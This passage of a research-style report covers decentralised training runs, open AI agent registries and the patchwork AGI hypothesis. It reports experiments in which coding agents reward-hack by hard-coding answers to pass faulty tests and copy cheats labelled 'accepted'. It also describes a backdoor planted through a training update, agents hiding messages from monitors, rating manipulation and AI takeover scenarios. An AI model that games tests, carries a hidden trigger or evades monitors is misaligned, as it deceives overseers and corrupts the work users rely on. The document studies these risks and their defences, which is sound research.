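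In that first run, a participant's pay depended on the square of its score. An account with a score of 10 would get a weight of 100, while ten accounts with a score of 1 each would get a combined weight of 10. This discouraged people from splitting their machines among many accounts, whereas SingularityNET's quadratic voting encourages people to use many accounts.

Scoring updates with Gauntlet is easier than judging translations, as validators on other Bittensor subnets do, because Gauntlet can measure whether an update improves the model's predictions. But better predictions do not guarantee a safe model. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system may miss some malicious behaviour, and that one bad update can do damage before its sender's score falls. For example, an attacker might submit an update that improves predictions on ordinary text but also teaches the model to respond to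 a secret phrase. Measuring prediction error on a random sample of text would probably not reveal this.

The scoring was also less decentralised than the training. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the most stake supplied both the saved copies of the model and the list of accepted participants. The researchers chose this arrangement for simplicity and said later versions could spread these tasks out.

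### The other runs, and who could join them

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text. About two of these are used to make a prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²³, operations.

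| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations | Open to anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | No, approved participants only |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | No, approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes, with eight B200 chips |
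| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Yes, after checks on hardware and connection |

INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 machines with a total of 112 chips. They trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then took 8.3 minutes to exchange updates. Covenant-72B was seven times larger but exchanged updates in only 70 seconds, which shows how much the compression helped. Consilience's MMLU score of 24.2 is no better than guessing, since each question has four possible answers, but Lidin and colleagues tested a copy from its first run while the project was still under way.

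For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning on an existing model with 32 billion parameters to improve its reasoning. In this method, the model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This suits scattered machines because each can produce attempts by itself with a slightly outdated copy of the model. More than 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites a later evaluation in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the cause may have been the reinforcement learning rather than the scattered machines. Prime Intellect trained the model's successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

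Pluralis-8B came closest to the idea of volunteers training a model on home computers. In Covenant-72B, every participant needed enough memory for the whole model, which rules out ordinary graphics cards. Pluralis instead split its model into seven consecutive stages. A piece of text passes through one machine per stage, and the corrections return by the same route. The machines would normally pass on 5,120 numbers per token, but Pluralis designed the model so that about 51 are enough.

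The run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026. Outsiders contributed 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For the same amount of computing power, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a centralised one with H100 chips. Avraham and colleagues also compared the run with a centralised reference, and the model's loss stayed close to the reference's throughout. This is better evidence than Covenant's benchmarks that training on scattered machines can work without making the model much worse, though the model here was much smaller.

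### Can the gap close?

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the computation behind the largest centralised models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range. Epoch AI also found that the computation used in the largest centralised runs was growing about fivefold a year. If that growth continued from 6 × 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the upper figure, the largest runs would use about 3 × 10²⁷ by the end of 2026, more than 6,000 times the computation used for Covenant-72B.

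Internet runs had been growing faster, about twentyfold a year since 2020. At those rates the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, so a thousandfold gap would close in about five years (Epoch AI says five and a half). But neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B exceeded the top of the 2025 range, so neither continued the trend.

Epoch AI concludes that training at the current frontier's scale over the internet is likely to be technically feasible, and that gathering enough machines is the harder problem. Slow connections are probably a smaller obstacle. When a model is split into stages, as at Pluralis, doubling its width doubles the data that passes between machines but quadruples the computation inside them, so machines training larger models spend relatively less time waiting for data.

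It looked at two earlier networks to judge how many machines a project could attract. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. In 100 days, that would add up to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, over 40 times Covenant-72B's total but only about a thirtieth of the 2025 frontier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that such figures do not translate directly to AI training, which is a very different kind of computation. Bitcoin's network consists of about $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Bitcoin's machines can't train models, so this comparison only shows how much people will invest when a network pays them well.

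From these cases, Epoch AI estimates that internet training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but it does not expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade. Even with equal computing power, they would train worse models because their computers communicate less.

The large companies can use the same methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the required connection speed from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a single developer might spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites, although Epoch expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

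To catch up, outsiders would need to attract far more machines, which depends largely on money. Covenant AI released its model under an Apache licence, which lets anyone use it for free, so participants were paid in Bittensor's tokens and not by customers. Pluralis hopes to solve this by never giving any contributor the whole model. People could then use it only through the network, and contributors could share the income.

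### Data, weights and the power to stop

Covenant AI chose and prepared the text for its model and put it online for participants to download. Participants had no vote on the choice, and Gauntlet gave them an incentive to train on the text it assigned. Covenant AI also decided how to adjust the training during the run. It changed the schedule to allow a longer run when fewer participants joined than it had planned for, and it reduced α from 1 to 0.65 when progress slowed near the end. These decisions were probably good for the model.

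The main validator could have halted the run by ceasing to select updates. Cloudflare, a large internet company, could also have stopped it, at least for a while, because all the updates passed through its storage service. Neither could have taken back the model, because every participant had a full copy. The participants could also have continued training with a new validator and different storage. The weights are now public, so nobody can withdraw them.

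Pluralis chose the dataset and ran the service that admitted new machines. Each machine had a temporary pass, and Pluralis could remove a machine by not renewing its pass. Pluralis also had every part of the model, because it ran the first and last stages alone and kept at least four of its own machines in each of the other stages. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, but this was true only of the outside contributors, each of whose machines held one stage. They say elsewhere that "this run was not decentralized" and that it depended on the company's machines.

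### What this means for rules based on computing power

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on the fact that training a powerful model takes an enormous amount of computing power. Until now, this has meant a large data centre, which is easy to find and has an owner whom a government can inspect or order to stop. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of operations, which is used as a rough sign of how capable a model will be.

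Such rules work poorly for scattered training. The machines may belong to dozens of people in different countries, and each site may be too small to attract attention. It may be unclear who counts as the developer, since each participant did only a small part of the work. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* adds that a fully decentralised network might have no obvious point at which a government could intervene, during training or when people use the model.

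The paper recommends that cloud companies check who their customers are, share information with one another and develop better ways to recognise large training runs. It also suggests research into monitoring mechanisms built into chips. Controls on chip exports would still matter, because spreading out training does not reduce the number of chips needed. The paper says that work on customer checks is moving too slowly, but that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences against misuse keep up.

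Epoch AI points out that rules enforced through large data centres cannot cover models small enough to train over the internet. Internet runs are still at least a thousand times smaller than frontier runs, so the rules can cover the strongest models, which supports a measured response for now. As internet runs grow, however, the rules will miss larger models, and a model that was at the frontier a few years earlier may still be dangerous.

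Governments also have the simpler option of placing duties on the organiser of a run instead of the owner of a building. Covenant AI, Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis are identifiable organisations that announced what they were doing. This would not work for a run without an organiser. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* found in 2025 that no project had achieved full decentralisation, but Pluralis hopes to build a system that needs no central coordination.

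## Open networks of AI agents, and the hypothesis that they add up to AGI

Covenant-72B was trained on many owners' machines, but it is a single model. The patchwork AGI hypothesis, from Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is that narrower AI agents could also become generally intelligent as a group, without anyone training a general model. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks, for example by searching the web or running code.

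The hypothesis has several forerunners besides the older theory of the global brain. Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind credit Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model of 2019. Drexler thought superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many task-specific AI services working together than from one general-purpose agent. They also cite a paper from the same year by Montes and Goertzel on AI distributed across a network. Goertzel set out to build such a system. Tomašev and colleagues worry that one could form without a plan, while most safety research prepares for a single powerful model from one developer.

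### Four agents and a financial report

Suppose an investor wants a report on a company. In Tomašev and colleagues' example, Agent A takes the request and divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D runs code to find trends in those figures. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. Together the agents can analyse the company's finances, which none of them could do alone.

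For such groups to become a general intelligence, their agents must have different strengths. Tomašev and colleagues expect this because developers give language models different tools and instructions, which improve an agent's work in one field and often make it worse in others. Specialised agents must also be cheaper than a general model, or nobody would use them. Finally, agents from different developers need a common way to communicate, which two standards now provide. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google started, lets agents give one another tasks.

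The network will stay sparse if every new agent takes weeks to set up, but if adding one takes almost no effort, the network could become complex before anyone has built the safeguards. Its abilities could also jump, because a coordinator that chose agents better would improve the whole group's work even if no other agent changed. The group could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs.

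A group of agents that can write financial reports is not an AGI, and a growing network might become one without a clear moment when it did. Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups that routinely solve problems too hard for any single member, across a wide enough range of subjects. They would also measure how quickly new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and map which agents communicate to find stable, busy clusters that might be turning into "intelligence cores". These checks require records of what agents do and with whom, and an observer who can read them.

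### One general model or many specialists

The economic part of the hypothesis has held up only in part. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not manage software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another DeepMind paper, lists much larger feats by AI systems. One system translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Another found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. A leading model can now search the web, read company filings, run code and write a summary, so it needs the tools that Agents B, C and D use, but not the agents.

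A specialist could still be worth hiring if it were cheaper. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, and another that puts the average at thirteenfold. At tenfold a year, a job that costs $100 today would cost $1 in two years, and today's best abilities would soon be affordable for jobs that now go to weaker models. But specialists are getting cheaper too, so a general model can still cost several times as much as a specialist even after its price has fallen a long way.

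How much that difference matters depends on the volume of work. Suppose a general model produces a financial report for $1 and a group of specialists does it for 10 cents. A firm that needs ten reports a month would save $9, too little to pay someone to connect the agents and check their work. A firm that needs a million would save $900,000. The economic premise is therefore strongest for routine, high-volume work and weakest for unusual requests, which are too rare to justify a specialist. A system must still handle those requests to count as general.

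Genewein and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the patchwork paper, treat groups of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with larger models, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves itself. On that route, general models come first and then work in groups. Such a group might consist of copies of one model inside one company, so it would be neither a patchwork of specialists nor decentralised. Tomašev and colleagues say their safeguards would be useful in that case too, because general agents would also interact.

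### What the open networks contain

An open network needs a directory so that agents can find one another and decide whom to trust. ERC-8004, a standard for such directories, went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and on two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. Anyone can register an agent by creating a token that points to a file, which should describe the agent and how to reach it. Customers can rate the agent in a second registry. The standard also provides for a third registry, where independent checkers would record whether an agent had done its work properly, but nobody had launched it on these blockchains by May 2026.

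Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the registrations and ratings on all three blockchains up to 13 May.

| | BNB Smart Chain | Base | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 90,145 | 50,985 | 32,343 |
| Share with a valid file | 83.3% | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 4% | 15% | 3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 59.2% | 90.6% | 73.5% |
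| Rated agents left without ratings once flagged reviews are removed | 77.9% | 86.8% | 15.8% |

Of the 173,473 registered agents, only about 12,000, or 7%, had a valid file that listed at least one service. Some of these may not work, since the count includes any service a file declares. On Ethereum, 53% of the registrations pointed to no file, and nearly half came in batches of up to 182. On BNB Smart Chain, most files were valid but listed no service. Among the agents there with a usable description, 91% advertised trading, mostly with wording from two templates. A patchwork AGI would need a much wider mix of skills. Base came closest to that mix, with agents for data analysis, software development and security.

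The ratings are even less informative. They have no common scale, so an unfiltered average can mix scores out of 5, scores out of 100 and sums in dollars. Between 98.7% and 100% of them came without evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Owners are not allowed to rate their own agents, but they can do so by opening another wallet.

Suppose an agent has nine ratings that average 80, and its owner wants an average of 90. One more rating of 180 would be enough, because (9 × 80 + 180) / 10 = 90. The registry accepts 180 because ratings have practically no upper limit. If the limit were 100, the owner would need nine more ratings of 100, which would cost about two cents in total at the median price on Base of $0.0027 each.

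To find reviewers who were working together, Xiong and colleagues traced the source of each wallet's first funds and flagged wallets that shared one. A shared source does not prove that the wallets had one owner, since unrelated customers of the same exchange might also share a source. But in the largest groups, reviewers moved from agent to agent and left the same scores and labels, as automated accounts would. The designers of ERC-8004 expected others to build better reputation systems on top of it and never meant the raw average to be a verdict, but those systems would have to start from the same ratings. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, which a single extreme rating can hardly move, along with requiring proof of payment and limiting the influence of wallets with a common funder.

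*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 registered identities on 26 blockchains in August 2026. Its numbers come from a public registry service rather than the blockchains' own records, and its figures for Base and Ethereum are lower than those for May, so the two studies do not give an exact growth rate. Both studies found that registrations are a poor guide to activity. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but 2% of the ratings, while Base had 10% of the identities and 79% of the ratings. Only 20,922 identities, about 5%, offered a service through MCP.

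Jin and colleagues also measured payments on Base through x402, a system that lets a program pay for each request in digital dollars. In 30 days, about 17,000 buyers made 11.6 million payments to 84,000 sellers. The payments averaged 5.5 cents and totalled $639,000. Machines are evidently paying for services in large numbers, as Goertzel predicted, but the payment records do not show what the buyers bought, or whether any agent combined several purchases into a larger piece of work. In a sample of wallets linked to agents that offered MCP services, nearly all the transactions the researchers could identify moved or exchanged tokens.

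Fetch.ai's Agentverse is closer to the network that Tomašev and colleagues describe, because it runs agents as well as listing them. Agents can search for partners, leave messages for one another and charge for their work. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, cite a count of more than 36,000 registered agents. In early 2026 they audited the 204 functions in the platform's developer documentation. Only 29 worked fully with an ordinary access key. Another 15 needed further permissions or information, and many of the rest had been retired or were not yet available.

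Dey and Viradecha list 62 capabilities that the platform lacked, although they admire it and consider it one of the most mature of its kind. It had no built-in way to organise a sequence of tasks among several agents, which the financial report would require. It also did not isolate agents from one another, had no system of rules to limit what they could do, and kept no lasting record of their actions, leaving little to examine for signs of an emerging intelligence core.

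Other agent software has similar weaknesses. Jin and colleagues used language models to sort 377 problem reports from public software projects, and 118 of the reports concerned missing security controls. One tool, for example, let an agent run any command on its host computer.

The open networks of 2026 are therefore a long way from a patchwork AGI. Their registries have many entries but few working agents, and there is little visible division of labour. More capable groups of agents may well be working inside companies, where no public registry would list them.

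### How cheating spreads through a group

A group of agents can be dangerous long before it is generally intelligent, because agents that behave well alone may behave badly together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the marking instead of doing the task.

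Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer. For example, a test might require an adding program to return 5 for 2 + 2. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail the test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent could break the instructions by adding a line that returned 5 for exactly those inputs. In teams, agents could also open a record of their teammates' programs. The record labelled a program "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it had not.

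Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat did so. This contrast exaggerates the influence of teammates, because the team instructions also stated that programs that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid added that sentence to the instructions for single agents, 30 of 68 cheated with nobody to copy. A fairer comparison comes from an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

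| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One example more than doubled the rate of cheating in every model in the table. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating therefore does not have to spread, but in an open network each owner chooses a model, and some will choose one that copies cheats.

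The ranking of models may also change with the setting. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which, according to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In the same experiments, agents based on small open models could pass the habit of cheating to stronger commercial models through code and shared memory. Code review reduced cheats in the finished work, but reviewing agents sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

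Catching a cheat did not stop others from copying it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. One reason may be that the cheat showed them how to pass a test that no correct program could pass. Vaid also thinks the word "accepted" works as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record said an audit had reversed the acceptance, which supports this view.

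Honest teammates could help if they spoke up early. After a teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted the cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see six neighbours' latest work, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first of two problems, 11% of the other agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the later figure was 12% instead of 30%. On the second problem, no agent copied the cheat.

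The experiments are good evidence about causes, because some of them changed only a label. They are weaker evidence of how often agents cheat in practice, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and a single OpenAI model accounted for four fifths of the agents. Still, the results are worrying for registries like ERC-8004. If agents treat other people's approval as permission, and a fake rating costs a fraction of a cent, an attacker could easily make a bad method look acceptable.

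### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose to protect networks of agents with four layers of safeguards.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Keep agents apart from critical systems and make harm expensive | Sandboxes, deposits, automatic halts |
| Agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out | Resistance to manipulation, a dependable off switch |
| Monitoring | Notice dangerous behaviour by groups | Human overseers, maps of which agents work together |
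| Regulation | Apply outside authority | Safety standards, insurance, limits on the concentration of power |

The central idea is a sandbox, a controlled market in which agents can trade freely with one another. Any action that would affect the outside world, such as a bank transfer, has to pass a checkpoint and might need a person's approval. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that each channel to the outside world makes the market both more useful and more dangerous, and that people cannot approve millions of actions.

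Inside the sandbox, deposits and fees would discourage harm. An agent might have to put down a deposit before a risky job, and lose it if an independent AI judge found it negligent. An agent that filled a shared database with text 95% the same as what was already there would pay a high fee, because the clutter makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. If the number of transactions suddenly soared, the market would slow down or stop. Overseers would keep some of the limits secret so that agents couldn't learn to stay just below them.

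Several imperfect layers can give good protection if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers independently missed one dangerous event in ten, all four together would miss one in 10,000. But if the same deceptions fooled all four, together they would still miss one in ten.

Vaid's results suggest two changes to the plan. First, having an AI judge reject bad work is not enough if other agents can still see and copy it. Vaid recommends accepting a program only after it has passed hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before then. Second, access to the permanent record that Tomašev and colleagues want for tracing a disaster to its source would have to be limited to overseers. If agents could read the record too, they could copy cheats from it, and nobody could delete them. But a public blockchain is open to everyone by default.

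### Who has authority over an open network?

Nearly all of these measures need someone who can exclude an agent. A sandbox has an operator who decides what goes in and out, but anyone can register an agent on ERC-8004 or Agentverse without approval. Dey and Viradecha consider it a strength of Agentverse that nobody can unilaterally revoke an agent's identity, whereas Tomašev and colleagues want to do this within moments to agents that betray trust.

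Paglieri and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Tomašev, saw the problem on a small scale. According to Vaid's summary, some agents in a research swarm noticed a cheat and reported it to the group, but had no way to stop it from spreading.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that their plan needs some central enforcement, and that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might take control of the enforcement system and switch it off or use it as a weapon. They call for ways to keep the enforcers accountable but do not offer a worked-out solution.

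*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) is a direct reply to the DeepMind paper. It proposes placing the rules outside the agents, in a public document that lists what is forbidden and the penalties. A monitor would watch agents' visible actions, without needing to know their goals, and a controller would impose the penalties. In one version, an agent that keeps breaking rules is warned, then fined, then suspended, and can regain its full rights through good behaviour.

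The penalty has to be larger than the gain from breaking a rule. If an agent earns $100 by fixing prices and then pays a $150 penalty, it loses $50. But the paper's formula leaves out the chance that a violation goes unnoticed. If the monitor catches only half of all violations, the expected penalty is $75, and price-fixing is profitable. The penalty must therefore exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. That chance may be small for agents that hide messages in ordinary text.

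Pierucci and colleagues also argue that their approach suits large networks. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs that might behave badly together. They say designers would have to check the rules only once, however many agents joined, and the work of monitoring would grow in proportion to the number of agents rather than the number of pairs. This probably understates the work, because a monitor can detect collusion only by comparing agents with one another.

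The proposal also does not settle who would run the monitor and enforce the penalties. On an open registry, a suspended agent could return by paying to register under a new name. The team has tested its rules in simulated markets, but it decides who takes part in those.

Another answer is to divide the authority. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes separate branches to write the rules for a task, carry it out and judge the result. Smart contracts would enforce the separation, and a "Judicial DAO" would handle disputes. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose blockchain and token the plan would use. Separate branches would be harder to capture than a single operator. But in SingularityNET and Bittensor a few people held the decisive votes or keys, and a few people could also end up controlling a Judicial DAO.

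Authority could also come from services that agents can't easily do without. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that insurers could refuse to cover unsafe agents, and that customers might pay more for certified ones. All the x402 payments that Jin and colleagues counted went through 21 known operators, who could presumably refuse to serve an agent. Companies that supply language models can also cut off access, and open-source agents such as OmegaClaw often depend on them. A network that relied on these companies for safety would be less decentralised than its registry makes it look. The companies would have the least power over an agent that ran an open model on its owner's computer and didn't need customers.

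## Whether decentralisation makes AGI safer, and who answers for harm

Supporters of AGI on networks without an owner often argue that it would be safer there, while critics think it would be more dangerous. They disagree partly because "decentralised" can mean either that many parties have to agree before anything happens or that each of them can act alone, and these arrangements have opposite effects on risk.

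### Spreading control to prevent a takeover

The best-known argument for decentralised AGI is that it would keep a few people from using AGI to seize power. Goertzel holds this view, and so does Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*. The argument has four premises:

1. Whoever has a much more capable AI than everyone else could dominate them.
2. A small group with that power would probably misuse it, or lose it to someone who would.
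3. If many parties have comparable AI, none of them can dominate the rest.
4. Those parties can live alongside one another without a catastrophe.

Whether a lead in AI turns into dominance depends on how AI improves. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that exponential growth preserves the ratio between two competitors, whereas faster-than-exponential growth widens it. Suppose one AI has a capability of 110 and its rival has 100. If both double every year, the leader is always 10% ahead. But better AI may also be better at AI research, so that the growth rate rises in proportion to capability. If the rates start at 11% and 10% a year, the leader is 22% ahead after five years, 83% ahead after eight, and eleven times as capable after nine.

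Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, defend the second premise. They distrust any self-appointed elite that decides what is best for everyone, even one made up of saints. They warn that outsiders might corrupt its leaders or take the project by force, and that a member might defect for money or power. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, adds that an AGI will develop good ethics only if it pursues broadly beneficial goals while it is growing up, rather than goals that mainly serve particular parties. This counts against raising an AGI to earn money, whether for one company or for token holders.

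The third premise is open to question. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, agrees that open research makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI, but he also describes a case where openness helps a small group to win. Suppose AGI requires three new ideas, and that within a few years a large laboratory has a 50% chance of finding each, while a person working in a garage has a 10% chance. If everyone works in secret, the laboratory is 125 times as likely to find all three. If the first two ideas are already public, it is only five times as likely to find the last one. Openness therefore makes a takeover by the person in the garage more likely, unless AGI also needs more computing power than a garage can hold.

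Most of the dispute is about the last premise. Bostrom imagines a microbe that is cheap to engineer, would devastate the natural environment, and is very expensive to protect against. In a world with many independent actors, one would eventually release it. If more actors had more capable AI, this would happen sooner.

Buterin largely accepts this. His term "d/acc", short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", means speeding up the technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. He warns that supporters of decentralised AI who neglect defence may prevent a dictatorship by the group they fear, but where attack is easier than defence, they leave a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a self-declared protector who never gives up power. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months because buildings filter their air and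 about 60% of people wear a mask or stay at home when a pocket air tester detects the virus.

The critics he found most persuasive replied that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, the filters and secure software will not be ready in time. He responded by proposing liability and an emergency brake on computing power. His argument therefore supports decentralised AI together with strong defences, and perhaps a brake, but gives little support to a network that only makes powerful AI more widely available.

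### Many AGIs that check one another

If one AGI might turn against people, perhaps others could stop it. Kristen Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, a researcher in a neurosurgery department, turned this hope into a design. It is supposed to work even when AI improves too fast for people to follow:

1. Developers store the key to the next generation of AGI, such as an algorithm for self-improvement, on a blockchain in encrypted form.
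2. The current generation, of perhaps 500 competing AGIs, considers whether to release it.
3. The code unlocks only if enough of them agree.
4. The new generation receives the code under a licence, a smart contract that also passes on the latest version of the values and controls.
5. If any party to the contract detects a violation, the component concerned can refuse to start or can shut down.

The default is to stay locked, as in a living cell, which can't divide until it has passed a series of checks. Carlson thinks a rogue AGI is far less likely to emerge from 500 AGIs that check one another than from a single AGI. He cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by having several of them do the same job.

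As with the layers of defence that Tomašev and colleagues propose, redundancy works this well only if the parts fail independently. Suppose each AGI has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous successor, and the majority decides. The table compares independent failures with a case where half the risk comes from a flaw all the AGIs share.

| AGIs voting | Chance of a wrong approval, all failures independent | Chance of a wrong approval, half the risk shared |
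|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 500 | practically 0 | 5.0% |

If the voters share a flaw, the last 495 make almost no difference. Carlson never argues that the voters would fail independently, and one part of the design makes independence less likely. The blockchain stores a set of ethical rules so that a whole class of AGIs can have the same ones. If those rules contain a mistake, all 500 voters will have it.

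Bostrom raises the same problem for open AI development in general. AIs that are copies or slight variations of one template might all have the same flaw in their controls, and openness makes this more likely because laboratories can reuse one another's code. Many agents on today's networks also rely on language models from a few companies. An AGI from a different company might notice what the others missed. Vaid's experiments give some support for this, since Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat that most gpt-4.1 agents copied. But the same experiments show that agents influence one another, so even different models may fail together if they can see each other's votes.

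Before relying on a panel of AGIs to review designs, developers could measure how often its members miss the same dangers. Suppose they show two AGIs many designs with planted dangers, and each misses 10%. If the failures are independent, both will miss the same design about 1% of the time. If both miss it 8% of the time, adding the second reviewer only reduces the misses from 10% to 8%.

A panel of very different AGIs could still agree on something bad for people. Carlson assumes that the AGIs already share humanity's values and will pass them on out of self-interest. Bostrom doubts that competing AIs would protect anyone else, and points out that competition among modern humans did little for other human species. He suggests that without a state strong enough to enforce the law on the AIs, people might be like the small principalities of 17th-century Europe, which had to hope they had allied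 with the winning side.

The lock also covers only the copy of the code on the blockchain. Carlson observes that great inventions rarely depend on one person. Newton and Leibniz arrived at calculus ten years apart, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. By the same reasoning, someone outside the system would probably rediscover a locked algorithm and wouldn't need the AGIs' permission to use it.

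### Wider participation and better oversight

Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, make a more modest argument. They say that a few companies decide how AI develops, and that these companies' views of right and wrong do not represent everyone AI will affect. They argue that a more varied group would notice more risks and choose fairer policies, and that a blockchain could make the group's decisions binding and keep a permanent record of what the AI did. All three worked for Algovera, which funds AI projects through blockchain voting, so they had a stake in the answer.

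One of their examples is a petition that 4,000 Google employees signed in 2018 against the use of the company's technology in autonomous warfare. Management gave up a military contract but could change its mind later because the employees had no vote. In a DAO, they argue, a diverse group of voters could turn such an objection into a rule that applied to every decision.

A DAO can just as easily make a narrow group's views binding. Clifton and colleagues cite an informal survey of 422 DAO participants, 79% of whom were men aged 20 to 40. They also acknowledge that a coordinated group could buy enough tokens to take over, and that large groups often fail to act on problems they know how to solve, such as climate change. They recommend more training and better surveys of who takes part. These steps might broaden the membership, but voting power would still depend on how many tokens each member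 holds.

Broad participation is also hard to combine with secrecy. Suppose a DAO discovers a technique that might lead to AGI and asks its members whether to develop it. They can't vote sensibly without knowing what the technique is. If each of 1,000 voters has a 0.1% chance of passing the details to someone dangerous, the chance that at least one will is 63%.

Bostrom's stronger argument for letting outsiders in is that developers can easily test whether their AI is capable but get much less feedback about whether it is safe, so wishful thinking can distort their judgement of safety more. Outsiders can correct this. They may also be readier to work on safety, since it benefits everyone and not just one company. Bostrom adds that an exceptionally careful team might do better without outsiders, but warns that most teams will believe they are exceptional.

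This supports giving outsiders access, which doesn't require giving them control. A company could let independent researchers examine its models and publish what they find while keeping the weights private. Bostrom similarly favours openness about safety measures and goals but has doubts about openness of source code. The best evidence for decentralised control would be a case where members without a financial interest had voted to stop something unsafe. Clifton and colleagues name SingularityNET as an early example of a blockchain governing AI research, but two years later SingularityNET's Supervisory Council reported that no independent body there could stop a project.

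The permanent record has a clearer use, which Clifton and colleagues compare to the sharing of accident data that has made flying safer. A blockchain would make it hard for an operator to delete the record of an embarrassing incident, but the operator could still choose not to record it.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer who publishes an AI model's weights cannot recall the copies. The argument against release is that some dangers, including serious ones, will come to light only afterwards, and people who want to do harm will keep the dangerous version. Carlson gives a simple proof that unrestricted access to AGI makes malevolent use certain, because malevolent people exist and could get it. Carlson's decentralised scheme therefore restricts access to the code through licences, though some blockchain enthusiasts would not call that decentralised.

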